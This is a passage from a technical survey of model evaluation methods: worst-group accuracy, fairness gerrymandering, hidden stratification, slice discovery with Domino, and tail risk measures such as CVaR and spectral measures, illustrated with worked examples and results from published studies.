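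### Whether worst-group accuracy rises with the average

Reporting the average alone would do less harm if models with higher averages also did better on their worst groups. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a linear relation between average and worst-group performance, and they found one themselves between worst-group accuracy and the macro-average.

The worst-group score and the macro-average tend to move together partly by definition, since with four groups the worst one has a quarter of the weight in the macro-average. In the ordinary average on Waterbirds, the smallest group has 1.2% of the weight.

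The relation can reverse when researchers train similar networks by different methods. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared ERM with methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. One of their datasets was UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading clues to the type of car. In the table, JTT stands for "just train twice", which gives extra weight to items a first model got wrong. The figures are averages over two kinds of network.

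| Training method | Waterbirds average (%) | Waterbirds worst group (%) | UrbanCars average (%) | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.8 | 75.8 | 94.7 | 47.7 |
| DFR | 96.1 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 66.2 |
| JTT | 95.5 | 88.2 | 93.5 | 65.0 |
| Group DRO | 95.0 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 68.9 |

On both datasets, ERM has the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy, while group DRO has the lowest average and the highest worst-group accuracy. This is expected if a shortcut helps with most images, because a model that relies on it less loses a little accuracy on the large groups and gains a lot on the small ones.

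Yang and colleagues found consistent and significant worst-group gains on images when they started from networks pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. Better features can help every group at once, whereas changing the training objective mostly moves accuracy from one group to another. A higher average is therefore better evidence that the weakest group has improved if it comes from better pretraining than if it comes from tuning the same network on the same data.

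### What higher worst-group accuracy can cost in precision

In the screening example of the previous section, precision fell as worst-group accuracy rose. Yang and colleagues point out that worst-group accuracy essentially measures recall, the share of a group's items that the model labels correctly. Precision also depends on how many items from other groups receive the same label by mistake, and when that label is rare, these mistakes can lower precision even as recall rises.

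Suppose a hair-colour model classifies 10,000 photographs of men, 200 of whom are blond. The first version below has an accuracy on blond men about equal to ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and the second version's is about equal to group DRO's. The accuracies on dark-haired men are invented.

| Version and actual hair colour | Predicted blond | Predicted dark | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, blond | 82 | 118 | 41% |
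| First version, dark | 98 | 9,702 | 99% |
| Second version, blond | 178 | 22 | 89% |
| Second version, dark | 980 | 8,820 | 90% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 41% to 89%, while precision falls from 46% (82 of 180) to 15% (178 of 1,158). One percentage point of accuracy equals two photographs in the blond group and 98 in the dark-haired group, so a change that raises accuracy in the blond group by more points than it lowers it in the dark-haired group can still add many more false positives than true positives.

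Yang and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two measures, but a model with better features could still improve on both. They consider the trade-off especially worrying in medical diagnosis, where a false alarm can lead to further tests or treatment.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Standard training still produces large gaps on these benchmarks. Wang and Lu report gaps for ERM of 21 points on Waterbirds and 47 on UrbanCars. Their own method replaces the part of the network's internal state that corresponds to the misleading cue. It reached 93.8% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 77.3% on the worst group in UrbanCars, with almost no loss in average accuracy. The method requires the location of the cue in each image, which is easy to get for a benchmark made by pasting images together and harder to get elsewhere.

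Progress is hard to judge from published figures because the same method can get very different scores in different papers. Two other recent papers report results on Waterbirds. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that needs no group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) takes its Waterbirds figures for older methods from earlier papers. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

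| Source | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | – | 91.4 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, no attribute labels | 69.1 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 64.9 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 89.7 |
| Garg and colleagues | – | 86.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Wang and Lu | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 89.8 |

The figure for ERM varies by 12 points, although it is the simplest method and the baseline for all the others. Much of the difference for JTT and group DRO comes from access to group labels. JTT doesn't use group labels in training, but researchers usually use them to tune it, and without them its advantage over ERM shrinks to about two points. Group DRO loses even more without group labels, because it can then use only the classes.

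Averages on Waterbirds are also hard to compare. Liu and colleagues report an average of 90.7% for ERM, and Wang and Lu report 96.8%. Some of the difference may come from weighting the groups differently, since the weighting affects the average substantially on this dataset.

Most of the image networks in these studies were pretrained, so pretraining alone does not close the gap. There is less evidence about multimodal models. Liu and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to direct a smaller network's attention to the bird or dog in a picture. They gave CLIP only the general category, such as "bird", because CLIP itself relies on spurious correlations when asked about the specific labels. The smaller network was substantially more accurate than CLIP. These experiments involve models far smaller than the leading multimodal systems of 2026, so they do not show how large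 the gap is in those systems.

### From constructed benchmarks to natural data

Waterbirds is useful because researchers know exactly what the shortcut is, but high scores on it may partly reflect years of tuning to one dataset. When Liu and colleagues removed the backgrounds and trained and tested an ERM model on the birds alone, it reached 85.6% accuracy on the worst group. They treat this as a ceiling, since a model that sees no background can't rely on one, and they suggest that methods scoring higher may have overfitted to the benchmark. Class imbalance could also explain the higher scores. Fewer than a quarter of the training birds are waterbirds, so an ERM model may still predict "landbird" too often without any background, and several of the higher-scoring methods correct for that imbalance.

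Established methods do much worse after a small change to the dataset. Liu and colleagues tested a version of Waterbirds whose training set has no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 46.4% for ERM, 56.5% for group DRO and 48.2% for DFR, compared with 79.7% for their own method. Methods that give more weight to a rare group need at least a few examples of it.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses small datasets to imitate the scarce data of medical and other safety-critical work. Most of its tests use 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the harder version of each dataset, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of cases. One dataset, drawn from Camelyon17, contains microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals. The hospitals' images have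 different colour casts, and nearly all the cancerous tissue in the harder version comes from one hospital.

The resulting model had a validation accuracy of 99.0%. It got two of the 200 validation images wrong, and those two were the only examples of one of the rare groups. On a large test set with groups of equal size, its accuracy was 55.3% on average and 9.2% on the worst group. A developer could not have told from two images whether the failure was systematic or bad luck. For the same reason, Delzer and Bender consider it unreliable to tune any correction method on such a small validation set.

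The conditions were deliberately harsh. The networks started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, and few real datasets have such a strong shortcut. Five correction methods raised worst-group accuracy on this dataset to between 23.0% and 68.7%. Bender helped develop the method that did best across all the datasets. In these tests, that method used a second model, trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert.

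The study also includes an unaltered dataset of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to tell early-stage follicles from growing ones. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. ERM reached 84.5% on average and 48.1% on the worst group, though the worst-group figure is rough because the test set has only about 150 images. All five correction methods raised the worst-group figure to at least 66.7%. A naturally occurring shortcut can thus produce a gap about as large as the one on Waterbirds.

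Results on other clinical data are milder. Using medical records, Pfohl and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of training for the worst-off patient group, and none consistently beat ERM. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ERM on two sets of patient records. GRACE covers people in hospital with acute heart problems in several countries, grouped by age and gender. MIMIC-IV covers intensive care patients, grouped by race and gender.

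| Dataset | ERM average (%) | ERM worst group (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 95.1 | 93.3 | 1.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | 80.0 | 72.1 | 7.9 |

A correction can't help much when the gap is this small, and it can easily do harm. Gourabathina and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy by 0.9 points on GRACE and 6.1 points on MIMIC-IV. JTT, tuned without group labels, did substantially worse than ERM on GRACE.

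The most likely reason for the difference is that these records contain no single feature as easy to exploit as a water background or a hospital's colour cast. Whether data are natural or constructed seems to matter less than whether an easy feature predicts the label for most cases and fails for a few. The figures also cover only the groups that the researchers listed. In medical images, for example, a broad disease label can hide a rare subtype on which the model fails.

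## Choosing the groups: named, intersecting and discovered

As the earlier split of group C showed, worst-group accuracy depends on the list of groups as well as on the model. Some splits matter far more than others. In the running example, the model gets 68 of the 80 items in group B right. Suppose the evaluator also knows which of two devices recorded each item and whether the recording was made during the day or at night. The table shows four possible lists of groups for the same 1,000 predictions.

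| Groups on the list | Accuracy of each (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 97, 85, 50 | 50 |
| A, B on device 1, B on device 2, C | 97, 85, 85, 50 | 50 |
| A, B by day, B by night, C | 97, 94, 20, 50 | 20 |
| A, everything else | 97, 78 | 78 |

Each device recorded 40 of the items in B, and the model gets 34 of each 40 right, so splitting B by device shows no difference in accuracy. Only ten of the items were recorded at night, and the model gets two of them right.

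Splitting a group can lower the worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. A group's accuracy is the weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so at least one part does no better than the whole. A developer can therefore get a higher figure by using a few broad groups, and a critic a lower one by using many narrow groups, even if both report the model's predictions accurately.

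### Combinations of attributes

Combining k yes-or-no attributes gives 2^k groups. Ten attributes give 1,024, so a test set of 1,000 items has less than one item per group on average. If a group can also be defined by only some of the attributes, as "women of any age" is, the count rises to 3^k, or 59,049 for ten attributes.

Evaluators can't avoid the problem by checking one attribute at a time. In this invented example, each of the four combinations contains 100 people.

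| Accuracy | Under 50 | 50 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| Men | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Everyone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Reporting accuracy separately by sex and by age would show 80% for all four groups, even though the model is wrong on more than a third of the younger women and older men.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, whether or not it is intentional. Their example is a classifier that approves only black men and white women. If the four combinations are equally common, it approves half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women and no white men.

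Their remedy is to audit a large but limited class of groups. One such class contains every combination of protected attributes. Another contains every group that consists of the people for whom some weighted sum of the attributes exceeds a cutoff. For each group, they compute

violation = group's share of the population × |group's rate − overall rate|

The rate can be the share of people the model approves or the false positive rate. For the false positive rate, the group's share counts only its truly negative members. A model passes if no group's violation exceeds a chosen tolerance. Because the formula discounts small groups, the amount of data needed to estimate all the violations grows with the number of attributes rather than the far larger number of groups.

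The discount can hide poor performance on small groups. Suppose the same formula is applied to accuracy in the running example. Group C is 45.1 points below the average, but it makes up only 2% of the data, so its violation is 0.9 points. Group A is 1.9 points above the average, but it makes up 90% of the data, so its violation is 1.7 points. The group with the largest violation is therefore the one on which the model does best. With a tolerance of 2.5 points, a group smaller than 2.5% of the population would pass however inaccurate the model was on it. Worst-group accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it gives a group of ten items as much weight as a group of 900.

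Searching such a large class is also hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that the audit is equivalent to a learning problem that no known efficient algorithm can always solve. The two are linked because a model must be treating some group differently if protected attributes help to predict its decisions. In practice, the auditor can fit a regression to those decisions and use the result to identify such a group. This shortcut can miss a group, so the model may still treat some group differently even if the audit finds none.

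Kearns and colleagues tried the method on 1,994 US communities, with 18 attributes that mostly concern race. The model had to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime. Training it against such an auditor gave a range of options, from a 12% error rate with a violation of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with essentially none. Predicting low crime everywhere would give an error rate of about 30%. They measured all this on the training data, so the results show that the procedure can work but not how well its fairness carries over to new communities.

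*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox for medical imaging, uses a simpler approach. The user sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. The toolbox then compares each group with the people who differ from it on every attribute, so it compares younger women with older men. In the table above, both groups score 65%, so this comparison would miss the problem. Comparing younger women with everyone else, who average 85%, would reveal it.

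### Groups that nobody has labelled

An evaluator can combine only the attributes that someone has recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets of the data that affect how well a model performs. For instance, the label "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different from each other on a scan.

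Their main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which is commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. The researchers examined an existing network for CXR14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and 80% did.

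The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. It had largely learned to recognise the drain, which is the treatment for pneumothorax. Patients without drains are untreated, and a missed diagnosis can be fatal for them, so the overall AUC overstated the network's performance on the patients who most needed an accurate diagnosis.

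The researchers describe three ways to look for hidden groups:

- **Listing subtypes in advance.** An expert decides which subtypes matter and labels them in the test set. On a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994, this showed that the model caught 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones. The method can't reveal a subtype that the expert did not think of.
- **Reviewing errors.** This is how the drains came to light. It takes less labelling, but it depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern, and rare subtypes are easy to miss.
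- **Clustering.** An algorithm sorts the cases by the network's internal features, and a person inspects the clusters with many errors. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method separated the known subtypes poorly.

The bone and joint X-rays also show that a model can perform poorly on a large group. Metal hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal images, where the AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% of the abnormal images, where the AUC was 0.76. The original labels had marked 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so part of this apparent failure probably comes from the labels.

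A hidden group can also explain a gap between named ones. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models perform differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the share of patients with chest drains also differs by sex. Once the researchers balanced the test data for drains, the difference in performance between men and women was no longer significant. A report by sex alone would have been accurate, but a developer who responded by collecting more X-rays of women might not have addressed the cause.

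Other differences in case mix can have the same effect. In Sutariya and Petersen's test of a skin-cancer model, accuracy differed significantly between patient groups but AUC did not, apparently because the groups had different rates of cancer. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) guards against this by sampling the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group.

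### Slice discovery, step by step

Slice discovery automates the search for groups without labels ("slice" is another word for group). Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a widely used method that covers the first three of these steps:

1. **Embed the items.** A pretrained network turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar items lie close together. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, which places images and text in the same space.
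2. **Cluster them.** Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points. Each cloud has its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. Items tend to end up together if they look alike and the model makes the same kind of error on them. A tuning weight sets how much the errors count relative to appearance.
3. **Describe each cluster.** Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then returns the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains.
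4. **Test the description on fresh data.** The evaluator gathers new items that fit the description, whether or not the model gets them right, and measures accuracy on them.

The last step matters because the algorithm looks for clusters with many errors. Suppose a model misses 10% of stop signs, both in snow and elsewhere. It misses the sign in 40 out of 400 snowy photographs, and the algorithm might return a cluster of 20 snowy photographs that includes 16 of those misses. The model's accuracy on the cluster is 20%, and "stop signs in snow" describes every photograph in it, even though the model is no less accurate in snow than elsewhere.

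The choice of embedding limits what the method can find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to remove irrelevant variation from a network's features, such as differences in how a machine took an image. If that variation defines the failing group, the features may not separate it. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that embeddings from outside models beat the tested model's features by nearly 15 percentage points on natural images. The advantage was much smaller when the model relied on a spurious correlation, presumably because its features had to encode the misleading cue.

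### How often it finds the right group

To evaluate Domino and earlier methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a planted group on which a model did badly. Some of these groups were rare in the training data, some broke a spurious correlation, and others had many wrong labels. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the planted groups, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of group.

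A trained model may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and the evaluation doesn't count it as a success when an algorithm finds one of those. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also used simulated models whose errors outside the planted groups were random. Even so, a method that misses most planted groups can't show that a model has no weak groups, and they warn that such a method could give developers a false sense of security.

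For spurious correlations in photographs, sorting items by true label and predicted label did better than Domino's mixture model. A calculation by Garg and colleagues suggests why this much simpler method can work. If a cue fails for 5% of items and the model's predictions match the cue 98% of the time, about 72% of the model's errors come from that 5%, so a list of the errors is already close to a list of those items.

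Later comparisons found similar results. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on four datasets with known weak groups. They matched each group to the most similar cluster and checked the ten items most typical of that cluster. With standard networks, 44% to 75% of these items belonged to the matched group when Domino formed the clusters, and 5% to 20% when plain clustering did. On Waterbirds, Domino's figure was 53% for the top ten items but only 5% for the whole cluster, so the model's accuracy on that cluster would be a poor guide to its accuracy on the group.

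Their own method scored between 78% and 100%, but it requires a network that first predicts concepts labelled by people. On Waterbirds, those concepts included the background, the attribute that defines the weak groups. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used 886 public test cases from the Domino project, and its new method also came first, usually with Domino second. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation and that researchers often design their own datasets, so these rankings deserve some caution.

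All these tests use known groups to pick out the right cluster, which a developer can't do. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested the more realistic task of looking at a cluster and saying what is wrong. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets of photographs and described a group on which they thought an object detector did badly. The researchers then gathered other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general.

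They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of those checked, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for a second algorithm called PlaneSpot and 35% for random samples of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random samples was statistically significant.

How well a description fitted its cluster did not predict whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. People also saw different things in the same photographs, and all three viewers agreed on only a quarter of the clusters. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, and offers developers a separate tool for checking them, designed to find every item that fits a stated criterion.

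### A clinical study from 2026

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied a simplified version of Domino to a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They used 223,228 images with unusually rich records. They found clusters in the validation data, assigned the 22,281 test images to those clusters and measured the model's performance in each. The table compares the 15 discovered groups with 17 groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and X-ray angle. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches.

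| | Recorded attributes | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 8 of 17 | 11 of 15 |

These gaps appear in images that were not used to find the clusters, and the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the gaps are not flukes of the search. Their meaning is less clear. In the least accurate group, the model labelled nearly every image positive, and about 61% of them were, so the group's accuracy of 0.61 is essentially the model's precision on those images. The algorithm clusters partly by the model's predictions, which made it likely to find groups like this and explains part of the wider range of scores.

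Other groups are more informative. One contained mostly men with a high body mass index, and the model detected only about 10% of its true cases. Another included many patients with pacemakers. Retraining with group DRO to protect that group raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%, though only 200 test images had pacemaker labels. Several groups had no clear explanation in the records. Two of these had similar profiles, but the model's sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points between them.

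As a check, the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays and linked them to the diagnosis. The algorithm separated all four combinations of marks, but these were strong, deliberate cues. Swapping CLIP for a version trained on biomedical data gave gaps of similar size but different groups, four of them associated with lung diseases. An evaluator who uses discovery therefore still partly chooses the list of groups by choosing the embedding.

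### Can any model pass?

If evaluators can define groups however they like, every imperfect model fails on some group. Kearns and colleagues illustrate this with the group of people a classifier misclassifies, for whom its accuracy is zero. In the running example, that group consists of the 49 misclassified cases.

Less blatant searches have the same problem. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of case, and an evaluator checks 100 separate groups of 20 items. Any given group has about a 1.1% chance of scoring 70% or less, but the chance that at least one group does is about 68%. The evaluator would probably find a "failing" group where none exists. If the evaluator then tested 20 fresh items from that group, the chance of another score that low would again be about 1.1%. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results.

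A held-out test guards against groups that have low accuracy only by chance, but a group can have reliably low accuracy and still be of little use to a developer. For example, "images on which the model is unsure" will probably have low accuracy in any new sample. A group therefore also needs a justification that does not depend on the model's errors. The law may protect the group, its members may use the system as a separate population, as the patients of one hospital do, or there may be a plausible mechanism for the failure, as with chest drains.

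Bissoto and colleagues reply that an unexplained group can still be useful, because a hospital can send patients in that group to a specialist. They are right about managing a deployed model, where it is enough to know that errors are more common in the group, but that knowledge is not enough to support a claim about who is harmed or a decision about what data to collect.

If an evaluator comparing two models searches for groups on which model 1 fails and then scores both models on those groups, model 2 has an unfair advantage because nobody searched for its failures. If each model is scored on its own discovered groups, the two worst-group figures are calculated over different lists of groups. It is fairer to search for both models' failures, write a definition of each group found, and score both models on the combined list using new data.

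## Quantiles, conditional value-at-risk and spectral measures of per-item loss

An evaluator without a trustworthy list of groups can instead sort the test items by loss and look at the worst ones. This requires no labels beyond those used for scoring. But the result depends heavily on how the evaluator scores each item, and with right-or-wrong scoring it gives almost no information beyond the average.

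### Definitions and how to compute them

Suppose a model has losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 on ten test items. The mean is 2.

The quantile, or value-at-risk (VaR), at tail fraction α is the smallest number such that at most a fraction α of the losses exceed it. At α = 10%, at most one loss in ten may exceed it, so the quantile is 5. Finance texts usually state the confidence level, 1 − α, and call this the 90% quantile.

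Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst share α of the losses. For n items, the calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the losses from highest to lowest.
2. Add up the first αn of them. If αn is not a whole number, add the matching fraction of the next loss.
3. Divide the total by αn.

At α = 20%, CVaR is (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5. At α = 25%, the tail holds two and a half items, so CVaR is (8 + 5 + 0.5 × 3) / 2.5 = 5.8.

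Including half an item keeps the measure well behaved on finite lists. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) compares CVaR with two simpler definitions, the mean of the losses above the quantile and the mean of the losses at or above it. At α = 25% the quantile is 3, and the simpler definitions give 6.5 and 5.33, compared with 5.8 when half an item is included. Terminology also varies between papers. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) uses "CVaR" for the mean of the losses at or beyond the quantile and "expected shortfall" for the version that includes a fraction of an item.

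CVaR also has a formula that involves no sorting, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced for investment portfolios:

CVaR = the minimum over c of [ c + (1/α) × mean of max(loss − c, 0) ]

For the ten losses and α = 20%, different thresholds c give these values:

| Threshold c | Mean excess over c | c + mean excess / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
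| 2 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 8.0 |

Raising c slightly adds the increase to the first term and lowers the second term by the increase times the share of losses above c, divided by α. The total therefore falls while the share of losses above c is greater than α and rises once it is less than α, so the minimum is at the quantile. In this example, every threshold from 3 to 5 gives the minimum, and the quantile is the lower end of that range.

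The formula is useful mainly for training. A developer can minimise it over the model's parameters and c together, without finding the quantile first. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the joint problem is also convex and has no poor local minima. The 1999 paper assumed continuous losses, and the 2002 paper extended the result to finite lists of cases, such as a test set.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) defines CVaR in another way, as the highest weighted mean of the losses when no item may have a weight above 1/(αn). This definition connects CVaR to worst-group loss, because no group with at least a share α of the items can have a mean loss above CVaR, whether or not anyone has identified that group. For the ten items with α = 20%, the cap is one half, so the worst weighting puts half on the loss of 8 and half on the loss of 5, which gives a CVaR of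 6.5. Any group of two or more of these items therefore has a mean loss of at most 6.5.

That upper bound may be far above the loss of any group of practical interest, because the worst items may have nothing in common except a high loss. Worst-case subpopulation performance addresses this by taking the tail of conditional risk, which is the expected loss among items with the same attributes.

### What a quantile leaves out

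Suppose two models have the following losses on 100 items.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 96 of 0, 4 of 100 | 100 of 4 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Quantile at α = 5% | 0 | 4 |
| CVaR at α = 5% | 80 | 4 |

A and B have the same mean loss. A has the lower 95% quantile, which is 0 because only 4% of its losses exceed zero. B has the lower CVaR, because A's worst five losses, four of 100 and one of 0, average 80. If A's four bad losses were a million each, its quantile would still be 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev consider this insensitivity to the size of tail losses a very serious shortcoming, since the quantile is only a lower bound on those losses.

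The quantile is also unstable. For model A, it is 0 at α = 4% but 100 at any smaller α. CVaR changes gradually, from 40 at α = 10% to 80 at 5% and 100 at 4%. An evaluator who reports the quantile at only one α may not know that a slightly different α would give a very different value.

A quantile is still the right measure when only the threshold matters. If a service must answer 95% of requests within two seconds, a three-second delay and a thirty-second delay count the same. Quantiles and CVaR also often agree for smooth, symmetric losses. In the 1999 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that if portfolio losses follow a normal distribution and the required return is binding, minimising either measure selects the same portfolio. Test losses are seldom distributed this way, because most are near zero and a few are large.

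### Coherence and pooled test suites

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. For losses on test items, they amount to the following:

- Monotonicity: if one model's loss is no higher than another's on every item, its risk is no higher either.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
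- Translation invariance: adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of the sum of two losses is at most the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR has all four properties. The quantile lacks subadditivity, as an example with two pooled test suites shows. Suppose a service uses one model to read a scanned document and another to translate the text. Each model has its own suite, on which 4% of items have a loss of 100 and the rest have a loss of 0. A job's total loss is the sum of the two models' losses, so the evaluator pools the suites by drawing one item from each and adding the losses.

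At α = 5%, each suite has a quantile of 0. If failures are independent, 1 − 0.96² = 7.8% of jobs involve at least one failure, so the quantile for the whole job is 100, even though the separate quantiles add up to 0. CVaR is 80 for each suite and about 103 for the job, well under the sum of 160. Merging the two lists of items would not show the problem, because only 4% of the merged items would have a loss and the quantile would still be 0.

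*Value at Risk Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* makes the same point about loans. If a loan has less than a 1% chance of default, its 99% quantile is zero. A large enough pool of such loans almost surely contains some defaults, so the pool's quantile is above zero.

Subadditivity matters to a developer who sets a loss limit for each component of a system. If every component stays within its CVaR limit, the CVaR of the total loss stays within the sum of those limits, however the component failures are related. With quantile limits, the system can exceed the sum even when every component is within its own limit.

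Some researchers think this criticism is overstated. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, finds that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. That may be fair for many financial assets, but it is less reassuring for machine learning, where the only condition the example above needs, a small chance of a large loss, is common.

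CVaR is a natural choice when coherence is required. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, describes it as the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses and never falls below the quantile. CVaR is also the basis of the capital charge for market risk in the Basel Framework, the international banking rules, according to *Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions* (2020).

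### Spectral measures

CVaR gives equal weight to every loss in the tail and none to the rest. Two models with the same worst 20% of losses tie at α = 20%, even if one is much better on the other 80%. Spectral risk measures let the evaluator choose the weights. With the losses sorted so that ℓ₁ is the worst,

spectral risk = φ₁ℓ₁ + φ₂ℓ₂ + … + φₙℓₙ

The weights φ must be nonnegative, add up to 1, and never give a worse loss less weight than a better one. Acerbi proves that a weighted average of sorted losses is coherent if and only if its weights meet all three conditions.

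For a continuous distribution, φ(p) is the weight at position p, where p runs from 0 for the worst loss to 1 for the best. The mean has φ(p) = 1 for all p. CVaR has φ(p) = 1/α up to p = α and 0 after that. The quantile puts all its weight on the point p = α, so losses worse than the quantile have no weight, which breaks the third condition.

The table applies several sets of weights to the ten losses.

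| Measure | Weight on 8 | Weight on 5 | Weight on 3 | Weight on each lower loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Equal mix of mean and CVaR | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.25 |
| Steadily falling weights | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 down to 0.02 | 3.16 |
| Quantile, α = 10% (not spectral) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

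Acerbi builds all spectral measures by mixing CVaRs with different values of α. The mean is CVaR at α = 100%. Acerbi considers no set of weights the natural one, and investors choose weights that express their own attitude to risk. For model evaluation, the equal mix has a practical advantage over plain CVaR because an improvement on any item lowers the measured loss.

Worst-group loss satisfies all four axioms of coherence but is not spectral, because it depends on group membership as well as on the sorted losses. Swapping a high loss in one group with a low loss in another can change worst-group loss without changing any spectral measure.

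### Right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose every loss is 0 or 1 and the model's error rate is e. The worst share α of the items then falls into one of two cases. If e is at least α, the tail consists entirely of errors, and CVaR is 1. If e is smaller than α, the tail contains all the errors plus some correct items, and its mean is e/α. Together,

CVaR = min(1, e/α)

At α = 5%, error rates of 1%, 2% and 4% give CVaRs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and every error rate from 5% upwards gives 1. CVaR therefore ranks models with error rates below 5% exactly as the mean does, and ties all the others. Zhai and colleagues prove this in *Boosted CVaR Classification* and call it a very pessimistic result, because no training method that yields a deterministic model can achieve a lower CVaR than minimising the error rate does.

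In the 1,000-item example from the first section, the original model had an error rate of 4.9% and the second model had 4.8%. The second model's accuracy on group C was only 10%, compared with 50% for the original. At α = 5%, their CVaRs are 0.96 for the second model and 0.98 for the original, so CVaR, which is supposed to expose weak spots, ranks the second model higher, just as the average did.

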